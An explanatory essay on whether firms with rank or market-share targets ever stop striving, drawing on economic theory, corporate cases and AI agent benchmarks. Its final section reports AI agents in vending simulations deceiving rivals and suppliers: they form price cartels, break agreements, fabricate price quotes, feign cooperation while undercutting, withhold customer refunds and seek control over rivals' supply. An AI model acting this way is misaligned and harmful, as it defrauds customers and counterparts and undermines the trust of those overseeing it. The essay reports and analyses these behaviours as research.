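*Racing to Ruin* is a working paper from August 2026, and its results are theorems about two identical firms that know exactly how dangerous their technology is. Its main example doesn't meet the paper's condition that the discount rate should exceed the difference between the two profit rates, since the discount rate is 0.1 and the difference is 0.25. The values above are still finite because the risk of disaster is so high.

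A more important limit for the question of rank is that the firms stop only because of the danger. Without it, their profits would always rise with further progress, development would cost nothing, and neither firm would ever stop. Neither has a rank or share target, so the model shows how rivals who care about their relative position can stop for a reason other than reaching first place.

Danger may not be enough to stop a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled firms racing toward artificial general intelligence, or AI that could do most of what people can do. Each firm chooses only once, so it can't respond if a rival stops. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though each expects success to leave it worse off.

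The later working paper *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that a firm can't restart and lets firms change speed whenever they like. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading technology is ahead of it. Firms may race forever, or they may pace themselves, with the leader slowing or pausing until the follower catches up and both then keeping level with safety research. When they pace themselves, the leader gives up its lead entirely, which a firm with a rank target couldn't do.

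Whether firms race or pace depends on the risk of racing, expressed as a constant yearly rate. With one set of numbers, racing is an equilibrium at rates up to 1 and pacing is an equilibrium at rates of 0.5 or more, so either can happen between 0.5 and 1. At 0.9, if its rival always races, a leader with a small head start does only 1.5% worse by slowing down than by racing, but that is enough to keep it racing. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, racing is more dangerous or firms are more patient.

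Pacing is harder to sustain when rivals can't see a firm's new technology until its release, because the firm can build a lead before they respond. At some levels of risk, pacing then survives only if the lag between development and release is short enough. If the risk is high enough, pacing survives however long the lag is.

According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, and he answered, "I think so." In another session, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer a slightly slower pace, but that an agreement under which "they slow down and we slow down" would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* presents both remarks as answers about a pause, though Amodei's was about speed.

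These remarks are easy to make, and a rival who doubts them faces the trust problem in the model. Better ways of checking what others do would help with part of that problem. In a statement reported by Fortune (2026), staff of several AI companies asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

### A position nobody can attack

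A leader can also rest if its position is safe, as Hörner's leader can once its lead is durable, or as Mearsheimer's regional hegemon can. A firm is this safe only if its rivals can't catch up and newcomers can't enter its market. A patent, a licence or control of a scarce mineral may prevent both for a time.

A large market share alone does not free a firm from competitive pressure. In 1982 the economist William Baumol described contestable markets, which firms can enter and leave without losing the money they invested. Suppose firm A is the only seller, spends 800 a year to serve the whole market, and charges its customers a total of 900. A newcomer with the same costs can offer to serve them for 890 and earn a profit at a rate of 90 a year until A cuts its price. The newcomer then sells its equipment for what it paid and leaves. A can prevent this only by charging about 800 from the start.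 It holds 100% of the market but has to keep its costs and prices as low as if it had many rivals.

Now suppose a newcomer must spend 150 on advertising that it can't recover, and expects A to match its price after a year. It will enter only if it can earn more than 150 in that year, so A can charge up to 950 without attracting it. If newcomers had to spend more that they couldn't recover, A could charge a higher price without attracting them.

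A firm with a rank target must work steadily to keep its price near its costs, much as it must work to maintain goodwill. Contestability therefore removes the easy profits of first place, but the firm can still satisfy its target.

Few markets seem to fit the theory closely. Airlines were a favourite example, because an airline can move a plane from one route to another. But studies of American fares in the 1980s mostly found that competitors already flying a route held fares down more than airlines that could have entered it. Baumol's argument depends on newcomers being quicker than the established firm, but an established airline can cut its fares within a day, much faster than a newcomer can set up a service.

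### Managers who prefer ease

In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A market leader with weak rivals could work hard for more profit, or it could accept less profit in return for an easier life. Other economists expected managers to use this freedom to expand their firms. In 1959 Baumol proposed a model in which managers care about size as well as profit.

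Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested these ideas with laws that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991, which made hostile takeovers harder. A manager who runs a firm badly may lose the job when a raider buys the firm, so the laws protected managers. A raider who bought a large stake without the board's approval couldn't merge with the firm or sell its assets for three to five years, and raiders often relied on selling assets to pay for the purchase. If managers wanted bigger firms, protected firms should have grown.

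Each law covered the firms incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore separate the laws' effects from those of local booms and recessions, which a simple before-and-after comparison of states could not do. For example, they could compare two factories in New York, one owned by a firm incorporated in Delaware and the other by a firm incorporated in California. Both factories were in the same local economy, but only the first came under Delaware's 1988 law. They used 224,188 yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

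Protected firms closed or sold fewer plants. The laws cut the yearly rate, typically about 9% of plants, by about 2 percentage points. Protected firms also opened or bought fewer plants. That rate, usually about 6.5% a year, fell by 2 points in most estimates and by 1 in another. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the researchers found no significant change in firms' size, whether measured by plants, capital, workers or output. They estimated that the number of plants fell by 0.7%, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so modest growth remains possible.

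Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff. Productivity fell, and the return on capital fell by nearly 1%. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that most managers with less to fear avoid hard tasks, such as closing an old factory or starting a new one, and may pay more to keep the peace with their workers. However, employment in head offices and other support offices rose by 8% to 11%, which fits empire building better because managers enlarged the staff around themselves.

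The timing suggests that the laws caused at least some of this. Plant closures and sales hadn't fallen in the year before a law passed, but they were about 1 point lower in the year it passed, 2.4 points lower a year later and 3.5 points lower after that. How well the laws protected managers is less certain. Bertrand and Mullainathan cite Hackl and Testani, who found that takeover attempts rose about 48% less in states with such laws, but also Comment and Schwert, who found little evidence that the laws made takeovers rarer.

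The test also differs from Hicks's case because the laws protected managers from raiders, while his monopolist was safe from competitors. Giroud and Mueller (2009) partly addressed this difference in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* by comparing the effects of the same laws across industries. After a law passed, firms' operating performance fell significantly and their wages, overheads and input costs rose where competition was weak, but the laws had no significant effect where it was strong. Managers seem to have reduced their effort only when neither raiders nor competitors could punish them for it.

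## Targets raised after they are met

Managers who would like to ease off after meeting a target can't always do so, because their superiors may raise it as soon as it is met. This *target ratchet* can keep a firm striving even if none of its rivals improves.

### How aspirations move

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon described someone selling a house who must answer each offer before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptance price and takes the first offer above it. Simon called such a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results an *aspiration level*. In the simplest case, as with a share target, every result above the line counts as 1 and every result below it as 0.

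Simon thought that aspirations change with experience, rising when people easily find satisfactory options and falling when they don't. He admitted that this principle was vague. He noted that people can also respond to failure by searching more, as when a seller who gets no acceptable offer keeps the price and looks for more buyers. Simon expected persistent people to rely more on searching and less on lowering their aspirations. He also thought that people probably don't raise and lower their aspirations in the same way.

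Richard Cyert and James March applied the idea to firms in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). As Luo and Shinkle (2024) explain, their rule combines three reference points, each with its own weight:

next aspiration = *u* × last aspiration + *v* × own result + *w* × peers' result.

The weights normally add up to 1. Suppose A uses weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and its peers are the leading firms in similar markets abroad, which always hold 50% of their own markets. A's first target is 60%, and it beats its target by 6 percentage points every year.

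| Year | A's target | A's result | Peers' result | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 66.0% | 50% | 61.4% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 67.4% | 50% | 62.7% |
| 3 | 62.7% | 68.7% | 50% | 63.8% |

If B spends 100 throughout, A's spending rises from 194 in the first year to 219 in the third, even though no rival has given A a reason to spend more.

Under this rule, A's target eventually levels off at 74%, because the further it rises above the peers' 50%, the more that 50% pulls it down. If A ignored its peers and used weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its target would rise by 2.4 points a year for about fifteen years, until too little of the market was left for A to beat its target by 6 points.

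The target in the table rises because A does more than meet it. If A ignored its peers and achieved exactly 60% every year, its target would stay at 60%. The rule can also lower a firm's target. With the peers included, a result of exactly 60% would lower the next target to 59%. A result of 50% would lower it to 55%. The target would rise indefinitely only if results kept exceeding it or a person kept setting it higher than the rule would.

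Firms seem to follow something like this rule. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* confirmed in a working company the laboratory finding that a new aspiration depends on the previous one and on how far results exceeded or fell short of it. But researchers know more about what happens when firms miss their aspirations than about how firms set them, as Keum, who studies performance targets, has pointed out.

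A firm can have good reasons to change its aspiration. A high aspiration makes a firm search more often for new products and methods, but according to earlier work reviewed in Denrell (2025), *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, long searches may not be worthwhile when the value of what the firm finds keeps changing. The best aspiration level may therefore depend on how turbulent the market is. A firm that raises its target after a success may have learned something about its market rather than become more ambitious.

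### What firms do above and below their aspirations

The management scholar Henrich Greve found in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* (2003) that reaching an aspiration changes what firms do. It would make little difference if firms always wanted more. His data covered Japanese shipbuilders and American radio stations, among others. Shipbuilders whose returns fell short of their aspirations spent more on research and were more likely to launch innovations. Radio stations became less likely to change their format as their audience rose above the level they aspired to.

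Cyert and March would have expected this, because they thought firms aim for satisfactory performance rather than the best possible. A disappointing result makes a firm search for something better, while a good result, according to the summary of their work in *Performance Feedback Theory*, strengthens the role of the current strategy. Firms above their aspirations don't necessarily stop trying new things, though, because they also have spare money and put some of it into experiments they wouldn't have approved in a bad year.

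This evidence supports the view that firms' goals can be satisfied, at least for a time. It is less direct than the frozen-rival test, because the researchers had to estimate each firm's aspiration from its past results and those of similar firms. A radio station may also keep a successful format because changing it would be risky, even if its managers are not satisfied.

If A relaxes when it beats its target of 60%, the updating rule soon raises its target to 61.4%, so a result that satisfied its managers one year may disappoint them a few years later. The people who relax may also not be the ones who raise the target. In a later review, Greve points out that organizations assign goals to individuals, who might not have chosen those goals.

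### Why managers hold back

People who know that success will raise their target have a reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, studied this in planned economies, where planners almost always based future targets partly on current performance. A factory that produced more this year earned a larger reward but could also expect a harder target next year.

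Suppose a company pays a sales manager 10 for each car she sells above her target and deducts 10 for each car below it. Each year it moves the target halfway toward her latest result. If she sells one extra car this year, she earns 10, but next year's target is half a car higher than it would have been, which costs her 5. The following year's target is a quarter of a car higher, which costs her 2.5, and so on. These losses add up to 10, so the extra car earns her nothing in the long run.

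She still gains a little by getting the money sooner. If she discounts the future at a rate *r* and A adds a fraction *λ* of any excess to the next target, she keeps *r*/(*r* + *λ*) of the bonus. If *r* is 10% and *λ* is one half, she keeps one sixth, or about 1.67. If she wouldn't make the effort of selling the car for less than 3, she will sell it under a fixed target but not under this one. In her last year before retirement she keeps the whole bonus of 10, so she has a reason to save her best effort for then.

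*Target ratcheting* (2015) describes budgets in which a good year raises the next target but a bad year doesn't lower it. Suppose the manager's results alternate between 66 and 54 by luck, and her target starts at 60. If A moved the target halfway toward each result, it would stay between 58 and 63. If A does this only after good years, the target rises to 63, then 64.5, then 65.25, and keeps approaching 66, although her results still average 60.

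Weitzman assumed that the planner fixes in advance the rule for revising targets and sticks to it. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) thought this unrealistic. In their model the planner sets new terms in each of two periods and doesn't know how productive the firm is. A productive firm that produces a lot in the first period reveals its productivity, and the planner then leaves it with less profit in the second. The firm may therefore produce less to look unproductive. To get it to reveal its productivity, the planner may have to pay a larger bonus in the first period than would be best if there were no second period.

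A ratchet can raise the target while reducing the effort people put into meeting it. If A's managers expect next year's target to depend on this year's share, they may prefer to finish at 61% even when they could reach 70%.

The evidence that this happens is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment where workers could expect firms to raise their requirements or cut their pay after high output. Competition in the labour market almost eliminated them, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. When firms compete for workers, a firm that punishes good performance can lose its best workers to a competitor.

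Senior managers may not suffer much from the ratchet either. *The Ratchet Effect* used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and found strong evidence that firms raise targets after good performance. But managers who had performed well tended to see their next target as easier, so the researchers rejected the idea that raising targets had weakened their incentives. If a manager who sold 100 cars can now sell 120, a new target of 110 is higher but easier to meet. The result was stronger where firms could make more credible long-term commitments, which fits Freixas and colleagues' view that the problem comes from planners who can't commit themselves. However, the study measured how difficult managers thought their targets were, and managers who have just done well may only feel more confident.

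### Four companies with public targets

General Electric, General Motors, Volkswagen and Toyota all had well-known rank or share targets. Because these cases were chosen for being famous, they can show that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs.

When Jack Welch became head of General Electric in April 1981, only a handful of its 350 business units were first or second in their markets, according to InformIT's *The Competitor*. Welch ordered managers to fix, sell or close the rest. *GE's Two-Decade Transformation* (Bartlett and Wozny, 1999) reports that managers often sold or closed these units. By 1990 the company had sold more than 200 businesses, which had provided a quarter of its sales in 1980, and had made over 370 acquisitions. When a rule applies only to the businesses a company keeps, the company can get rid of those that don't meet it, so the rule is easier to satisfy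 than it looks.

Welch also changed the standard for judging results from the company's own past to its competitors' performance, asking, for example, whether a business had gained market share. In Cyert and March's rule, this means putting less weight on the firm's own past results and more on those of its peers.

In 1987, with most of the restructuring nearly finished, Welch raised the standard: a business now had to be first or second in the world. A few months later he agreed to exchange the struggling consumer electronics business for the medical imaging business of Thomson, a French company. Competition was part of the reason, since Japanese firms had been attacking General Electric's markets for years. But a business that was second in America and fifth in the world stopped meeting the target when Welch changed it, even if its competitors had done nothing.

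Welch later changed the target again. Knowledge at Wharton's *Life According to Jack* reports that he discovered managers had defined their markets so narrowly that virtually every product was number one. He told them to redefine the markets so that no product had a share above 10%. If A sells 60 units in a market of 100, it would have to define its market as at least 600 units. The order was partly a correction, because managers had met the rank target only on paper. But it could also keep raising the target indefinitely, since a product that grew past 10% would need a wider market again. Knowledge at Wharton credits the order with enormous gains over the following decade, though the American economy also grew strongly in those years. Fortune later asked whether market share should still be the main aim of American companies.

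General Motors wanted 29% of the American car and truck market in the early 2000s, and its executives wore lapel pins with the number on them. The company had about 28% in 2002. Gary Cowger, who ran its North American business, reportedly said that he would wear the pin until the company reached 29% and would then probably buy one that said 30. He may have been joking, but his remark describes a ratchet, in which meeting a target leads to a higher one. GM never got to raise the target because its rivals were improving. Its share was below 25% by 2006 and about a fifth in 2009, when it went through bankruptcy. By then managers had already begun to cut low-profit sales to rental companies, which reduced its share. The bankruptcy plan was backed by the US government, which became the majority owner. It cut several brands and aimed to make the company profitable with fewer sales.

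Martin Winterkorn became Volkswagen's chief executive in 2007 and soon set out a plan to overtake Toyota and become the world's leading carmaker by 2018. The plan called for annual sales of more than 10 million vehicles and a pre-tax profit of at least 8% of sales. Volkswagen passed 10 million in 2014, four years early, and outsold Toyota in the first half of 2015. That September, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and Winterkorn resigned. His successor, Matthias Müller, said selling a hundred thousand cars more or fewer than a big competitor wasn't the point. In June 2016 he announced a new strategy for 2025, which emphasized electric cars and profitability but didn't include a sales rank. Volkswagen still outsold Toyota every year from 2016 to 2019, so it met the original target for 2018 after its managers had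 dropped it.

Toyota held a little over 10% of the world market in 2002, when its president, Fujio Cho, announced an aim of about 15% by the early 2010s. In 2007 the next president, Katsuaki Watanabe, planned to sell 10.4 million vehicles in 2009, more than any carmaker had ever sold in a year. Toyota became the largest carmaker by sales in 2008, which would have met a target of being first, but its share was about 13%, still short of 15%. The financial crisis then cut demand, and Toyota recalled millions of cars over problems with unintended acceleration. Akio Toyoda, who had become president in 2009, told the US Congress in February 2010 that the company had grown faster than it could develop its people and organization. Toyota's new plan in 2011 had no global share target and instead set a goal of an operating profit of about 5% of sales, even in bad conditions.

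Only General Electric clearly raised a target after managers had met it or come close. The other three companies eventually replaced a rank or share target, after a crisis, with aims that gave more weight to profit. Company leaders made the decision in every case, and at Volkswagen and Toyota a new chief executive changed the target his predecessors had set. Whether a target keeps being raised therefore depends on who controls it and what happens to them, and isn't an automatic result of having a target.

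### Which firms remain

Firms in general can also seem to want to grow without limit when none of them do. For example, a market might start with 100 firms of equal size. Ninety are content to stay as they are, and ten want to become a hundred times larger and grow 10% a year until they do. After 24 years those ten make more than half of all sales. After 49 years they have reached their targets and stop, with about 92% of sales. All 100 firms had satiable goals and none raised its target, but for nearly half a century an observer would have seen mostly expansion.

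Economists have long argued that competition selects firms in roughly this way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, everyone still travelling is on that road, and they look as if they had planned well even though they were lucky. Firms likewise survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they do.

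Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum profits. It has to do better than its actual competitors, and "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". He therefore gives no reason why a contented firm should disappear while it covers its costs. Selection favours expansion only if growth helps a firm survive, for example by lowering its costs, or if expanding firms take customers that contented firms need.

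He also warned against seeing purpose in long success. If two million Parisians formed pairs and bet on coin tosses, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped when its players were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. In each of those pairs, one player would have led the whole time. A firm that has been first for decades may have stayed there partly through the same kind of luck.

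Milton Friedman suggested in 1953 that competition removes firms that don't maximize profit, so economists can treat the survivors as profit maximizers. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, built a model in which almost the opposite happens. A firm's earnings vary at random, its owner decides how much to pay out, and the firm fails if its capital runs out. Money kept in the firm earns less and less as capital grows, so an owner who wants the most profit for investors keeps capital up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. The firm's reserve therefore never grows beyond that level, and a run of losses eventually ruins it.

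In the simplest version of the model, suppose a firm earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and investors discount the future at 5%. The profit-maximizing owner keeps at most about 84 in the firm. Under this owner, a firm that starts with 84 is certain to fail eventually, after about 120 years on average. If a more cautious owner starts with the same 84 but pays out a steady 5 a year and keeps the rest, the firm has about an 88% chance of never failing. But it is worth only about 94 to its investors, compared with 200 for the first firm.

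Cautious firms can still attract money, because the best firms earn more than investors require and their owners can use the difference as they like. If cautious and profit-maximizing firms both keep entering the market, the share of survivors that maximize profit shrinks toward zero. The survivors Dutta and Radner describe keep adding to their reserves, which are a safety margin in the terms used earlier. This looks like an endless desire for more, but the owner may care only about staying in business.

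The theorem applies to the very long run, and most firms close for other reasons before 120 years have passed. The theorem also depends on the best firms being hard to copy. If others could copy them instantly and without limit, investors would fund only profit maximizers. Dutta and Radner left out takeovers, which might punish an owner who hoards too much. The firms in their model compete for investors' money but not for customers.

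Competition for customers is another reason profit maximizers may not survive best. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can gain an advantage by giving up some profit if its rivals lose more. In the earlier contest for a market worth 100, A gave up only 1 in profit by insisting on a 60% share, while B lost 9. If the less profitable firm is more likely to fail, A's share target helps it outlast B, but only while B doesn't also insist on 60%.

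## What AI agents have done when given targets and rivals

Researchers can rerun an experiment on an AI agent with a different instruction, which they can't do with General Motors' history. An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps, for example by sending emails, ordering stock and setting prices. The experiments most like two firms competing for a market come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has AI agents run simulated and real vending machines. What these experiments imply about rank targets depends on the instruction the agents received, and press reports disagree about what it was.

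### One agent without rivals

In Andon Labs' simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists difficulties including hostile suppliers, late deliveries, refund demands and a daily fee. The score is the agent's year-end balance, averaged over five runs. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

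Andon Labs' prompt for this benchmark tells the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year. The prompt sets a time limit but no target balance, so no balance counts as enough. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, averaged $11,182 and took first place on the leaderboard. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, so even the top agent could have earned much more.

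An agent that keeps earning is following this instruction. The daily fee is another reason to keep selling, because the agent's balance would shrink if it stopped, as firm A's goodwill did. The solo benchmark therefore can't show whether an agent would be content with a limited target.

### Three agents in one market

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. TechFeed describes a round on 24 July 2026 between Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

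All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. Sol promised that everyone would sell out at a profit within a couple of days (Reece, 2026). When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), so a one-cent price difference matters a great deal. The daily profits below are for a hypothetical market where customers buy 300 bottles a day, always from the cheapest seller, sellers with equal prices split the sales, and the machines can hold enough stock.

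| Prices | Sol | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $65 | $65 | $65 |
| Sol charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $192 | $0 | $0 |
| Sol and Opus 5 charge $2.14, Kimi K3 $2.15 | $96 | $96 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $64 | $64 | $64 |

Sol almost triples its profit until the others respond, and it loses only a dollar a day once they have all matched its price. Each of them then has the same reason to charge $2.13. Under the proportional rule, a seller with a slight advantage would gain only a slightly larger share.

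The price cut doesn't reveal what Sol was aiming for. It would raise Sol's balance, help Sol rank first and widen its lead, so an agent with any of these goals had reason to cut the price.

The later moves that TechFeed describes are equally ambiguous. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but didn't report Sol to the management, which the agents could contact about unfair behaviour. Opus 5 then followed the price cut, and Sol asked the management to penalize Opus 5. Opus 5 proposed dividing the market so that the agents would sell different products. It rejected another proposed price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. When it later offered a truce in the price war, its reasoning showed that it planned to appear cooperative while still undercutting the others on the highest-margin products.

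Andon Labs counted 11 agreements broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says that these counts cover all the runs. They don't measure how often each model kept its agreements, since a model that makes more agreements has more to break. In one case, Opus 5 abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 but didn't tell it for a week, and both rivals undercut Kimi K3 in the meantime.

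Opus 5 also started selling wholesale without being told to, offering other agents bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Suppose it could buy bottles for $1.20 and resell them for $1.40 to a rival who had been paying $1.50. Opus 5 would earn 20 cents on each bottle, and the rival would save 10 cents but could no longer undercut Opus 5. This resembles the earlier case of firm A tying up B's suppliers to keep B where it is. An agent could do this to protect its lead if it wanted only to be first, or to increase its profit if it wanted as much money as possible.

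Opus 5 also often treated customers badly. TechRepublic reports that it paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, while Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and computing effort, with no clear penalty. It gained little by withholding refunds, since Sol's came to only about $109 a run, compared with a final balance of $7,400.

The management answered every complaint with the same automatic message and never intervened. In a real market, customers would usually stop buying or a regulator would eventually act. These agents' behaviour may therefore reflect weak enforcement as much as competition.

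### What the agents had to achieve

TechRepublic says each model's mission was to make more money than the others. TechFeed gives Opus 5's $11,182 as its average from the solo benchmark, which matches Epoch AI's account of how Andon Labs calculates solo scores. TechRepublic instead says Opus 5 earned that amount in a year of competition, but Opus 5 came second in the Arena, where $11,182 would have won easily.

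It is less clear what the Arena agents were told. In its May 2026 post on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs said that winning Vending-Bench means maximizing one's money balance over time. But a page of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Andon Labs*, quotes an Arena prompt that tells agents they are competing and that "only the most profitable agents" will survive the year. The notes describe this as a threat to shut down agents that underperform. Accounts of the July round paraphrase the instruction and don't establish whether those agents received the same threat.

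Each version asks for something different:

- An agent that must maximize its balance has the same open-ended goal as in the solo benchmark.
- An agent that must earn more than the others has a rank target, which a lead of one dollar at the end of the year would meet.
- An agent that must be among "the most profitable" also has a rank target, but it doesn't know how many places are safe. If two of three agents survive, Opus 5 succeeded by coming second. An agent that doesn't know this has reason to aim for first place as a safety margin.

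An agent might also receive two of these instructions together, such as an order to maximize money and a threat against low earners. The threat concerns rank, but the order is still open-ended, so the added rank target doesn't give the agent a reason to stop.

To learn which goal an agent is pursuing, researchers would have to offer it a choice in which the goals conflict. Suppose Sol has $7,400 late in the year, Opus 5 has $7,000, and Sol can choose among three policies.

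| Sol's policy | Sol's final balance | Opus 5's final balance | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise prices together | $7,900 | $8,000 | –$100 |
| Keep prices as they are | $7,700 | $7,300 | $400 |
| Start a price war | $7,500 | $6,600 | $900 |

An agent that maximizes its balance would join in raising prices and accept second place. One that wants the greatest lead would start the price war, although it would end with $400 less than it could have had. One that wants only to be first could keep prices as they are or start the war. These goals are harder to tell apart in the incidents reported from the Arena, because even sabotage can serve an agent that wants only money, since a rival with higher costs has to charge higher prices.

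The agents may also interpret a target differently than its author meant it. They often recognize that they are in a simulation, and may assume it is a game in which a higher score is always better. Such an agent might keep earning after meeting a rank target, even if the prompt said that first place was enough.

Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that this awareness doesn't make the results harmless. People can tell a video game from real life, but he thinks nobody has established that AI models can distinguish a benchmark from real operations as reliably. His argument is about whether agents would behave badly in real businesses. It doesn't address whether they would stop once they reached a real rank target, and the behavior of agents that treat the Arena as a game may be misleading evidence about that.

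### Winning with and without misconduct

Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, competed in the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to Inc. It organized a price cartel, which Futurism reports raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also told a supplier that others were offering crisps for 50 to 80 cents, but Andon Labs says the model made up those quotes. Opus 4.6 steered competitors to expensive suppliers, denied it months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

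Its successor, Opus 4.7, behaved similarly and lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both models received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. GPT-5.5 paid all of them, and Opus 4.7 paid none. Opus 4.7 also made up price quotes from other suppliers, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Andon Labs said GPT-5.5 won without any misconduct but also that it took part in price cartels, so the first claim holds only if cartels don't count as misconduct.

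Opus 4.8 was more honest but did worse. Andon Labs found price fixing in its runs but none of the deception or attempts to gain power over others that it had seen in other recent Claude models. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, though its scruples don't seem to have been the main reason. In Vending-Bench, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It often left its machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept its price for Coke well above its competitors' after sales had stopped.

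The next model in the series, Claude Fable 5, returned to some of the earlier tactics and finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three to start a price cartel in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Before Opus 5 made its wholesale offer, Fable 5 had also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

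In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain its cartels, because the share of Fable 5's emails devoted to coordination was also more than twice as large.

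These results suggest that an agent doesn't have to cheat to come first. GPT-5.5 made no false claims to suppliers and beat three Claude models, two of which did. In July, Sol won while paying far more in refunds than Opus 5, though it had also broken its own price floor. The results don't show that honesty helps an agent win, because the models also differ in how well they buy, price and keep their machines stocked. To test that, researchers would have to run the same model with and without a rule against deception.

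Explicit rules do seem to affect behaviour in a related setting, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which AI systems manage other AI systems. TechRepublic reports that a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. Rules about conduct limit how an agent pursues its target, but they don't make the target easier to satisfy. An agent could keep every agreement, pay every refund and still try to earn as much as possible.

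Agents also gave different reasons for declining to collude. Opus 4.8 once refused to fix prices because doing so was risky and probably against the rules, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 appealed to ethics and integrity. In a market where management never punishes collusion, an agent that avoids it only for fear of punishment may start colluding once it learns this.

### Keeping a quantity near a level

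An agent can be tested for open-ended behaviour without any rivals if its instruction sets a limit. *BioBlue* (2025, revised 2026) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in this way. In ten runs of 100 steps each, a model had to keep a quantity near a given level. The models sometimes drifted into increasing it without limit instead.

The target in *BioBlue* is stricter than a rank or share target. A firm that wants at least 40% of a market still meets its target at 55%, but an agent that must keep a quantity near 40 has failed if it reaches 55. Growth beyond that level is therefore a mistake whatever else the agent wants, so there is no need to work out whether it was keeping a safety margin against a rival.

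This would be a different source of endless striving from those considered so far. The target can be met and no competitor is moving, but the agent doesn't act on the target it received. It may have lost track of the instruction, or it may tend to treat any number it controls as a score to increase. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by starting the quantity well above the target. An agent that had only lost track of the instruction should lower the quantity about as often as it raises one that starts too low. An agent that treats the number as a score would let it keep rising.

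Both models date from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest. We can't infer from it how often Opus 5 or Sol would make the same mistake. Ten runs is also a small sample, so even if a newer model succeeded in all ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Newer models still have trouble with long runs. When an agent's record of its work grows too long, the system replaces it with a shorter summary. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 did worse at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below, and suspected that the extra reasoning filled its memory and led to more summaries. Opus 4.8 also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times in a run. A rewrite could change an instruction to finish first into "make as much money as possible", and the agent could then pursue the wrong goal for the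 rest of the year. Andon Labs doesn't report this happening, and it would be hard to notice in Vending-Bench because the original instruction there is already to make as much money as possible.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments gives the same agent a plain rank or share target and then compares how it behaves against frozen rivals with how it behaves against responsive ones. The market in which share is proportional to spending would be a good place to start, because it gives a definite prediction for each goal.

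Suppose each agent has 1,000 to spend and its rival has already spent 100. One group of agents must hold at least 60% of the market and is told that a larger share is no better. Another group must get as far ahead as possible. The owner keeps any money the agents don't spend, so agents that have met their target have a reason to stop spending.

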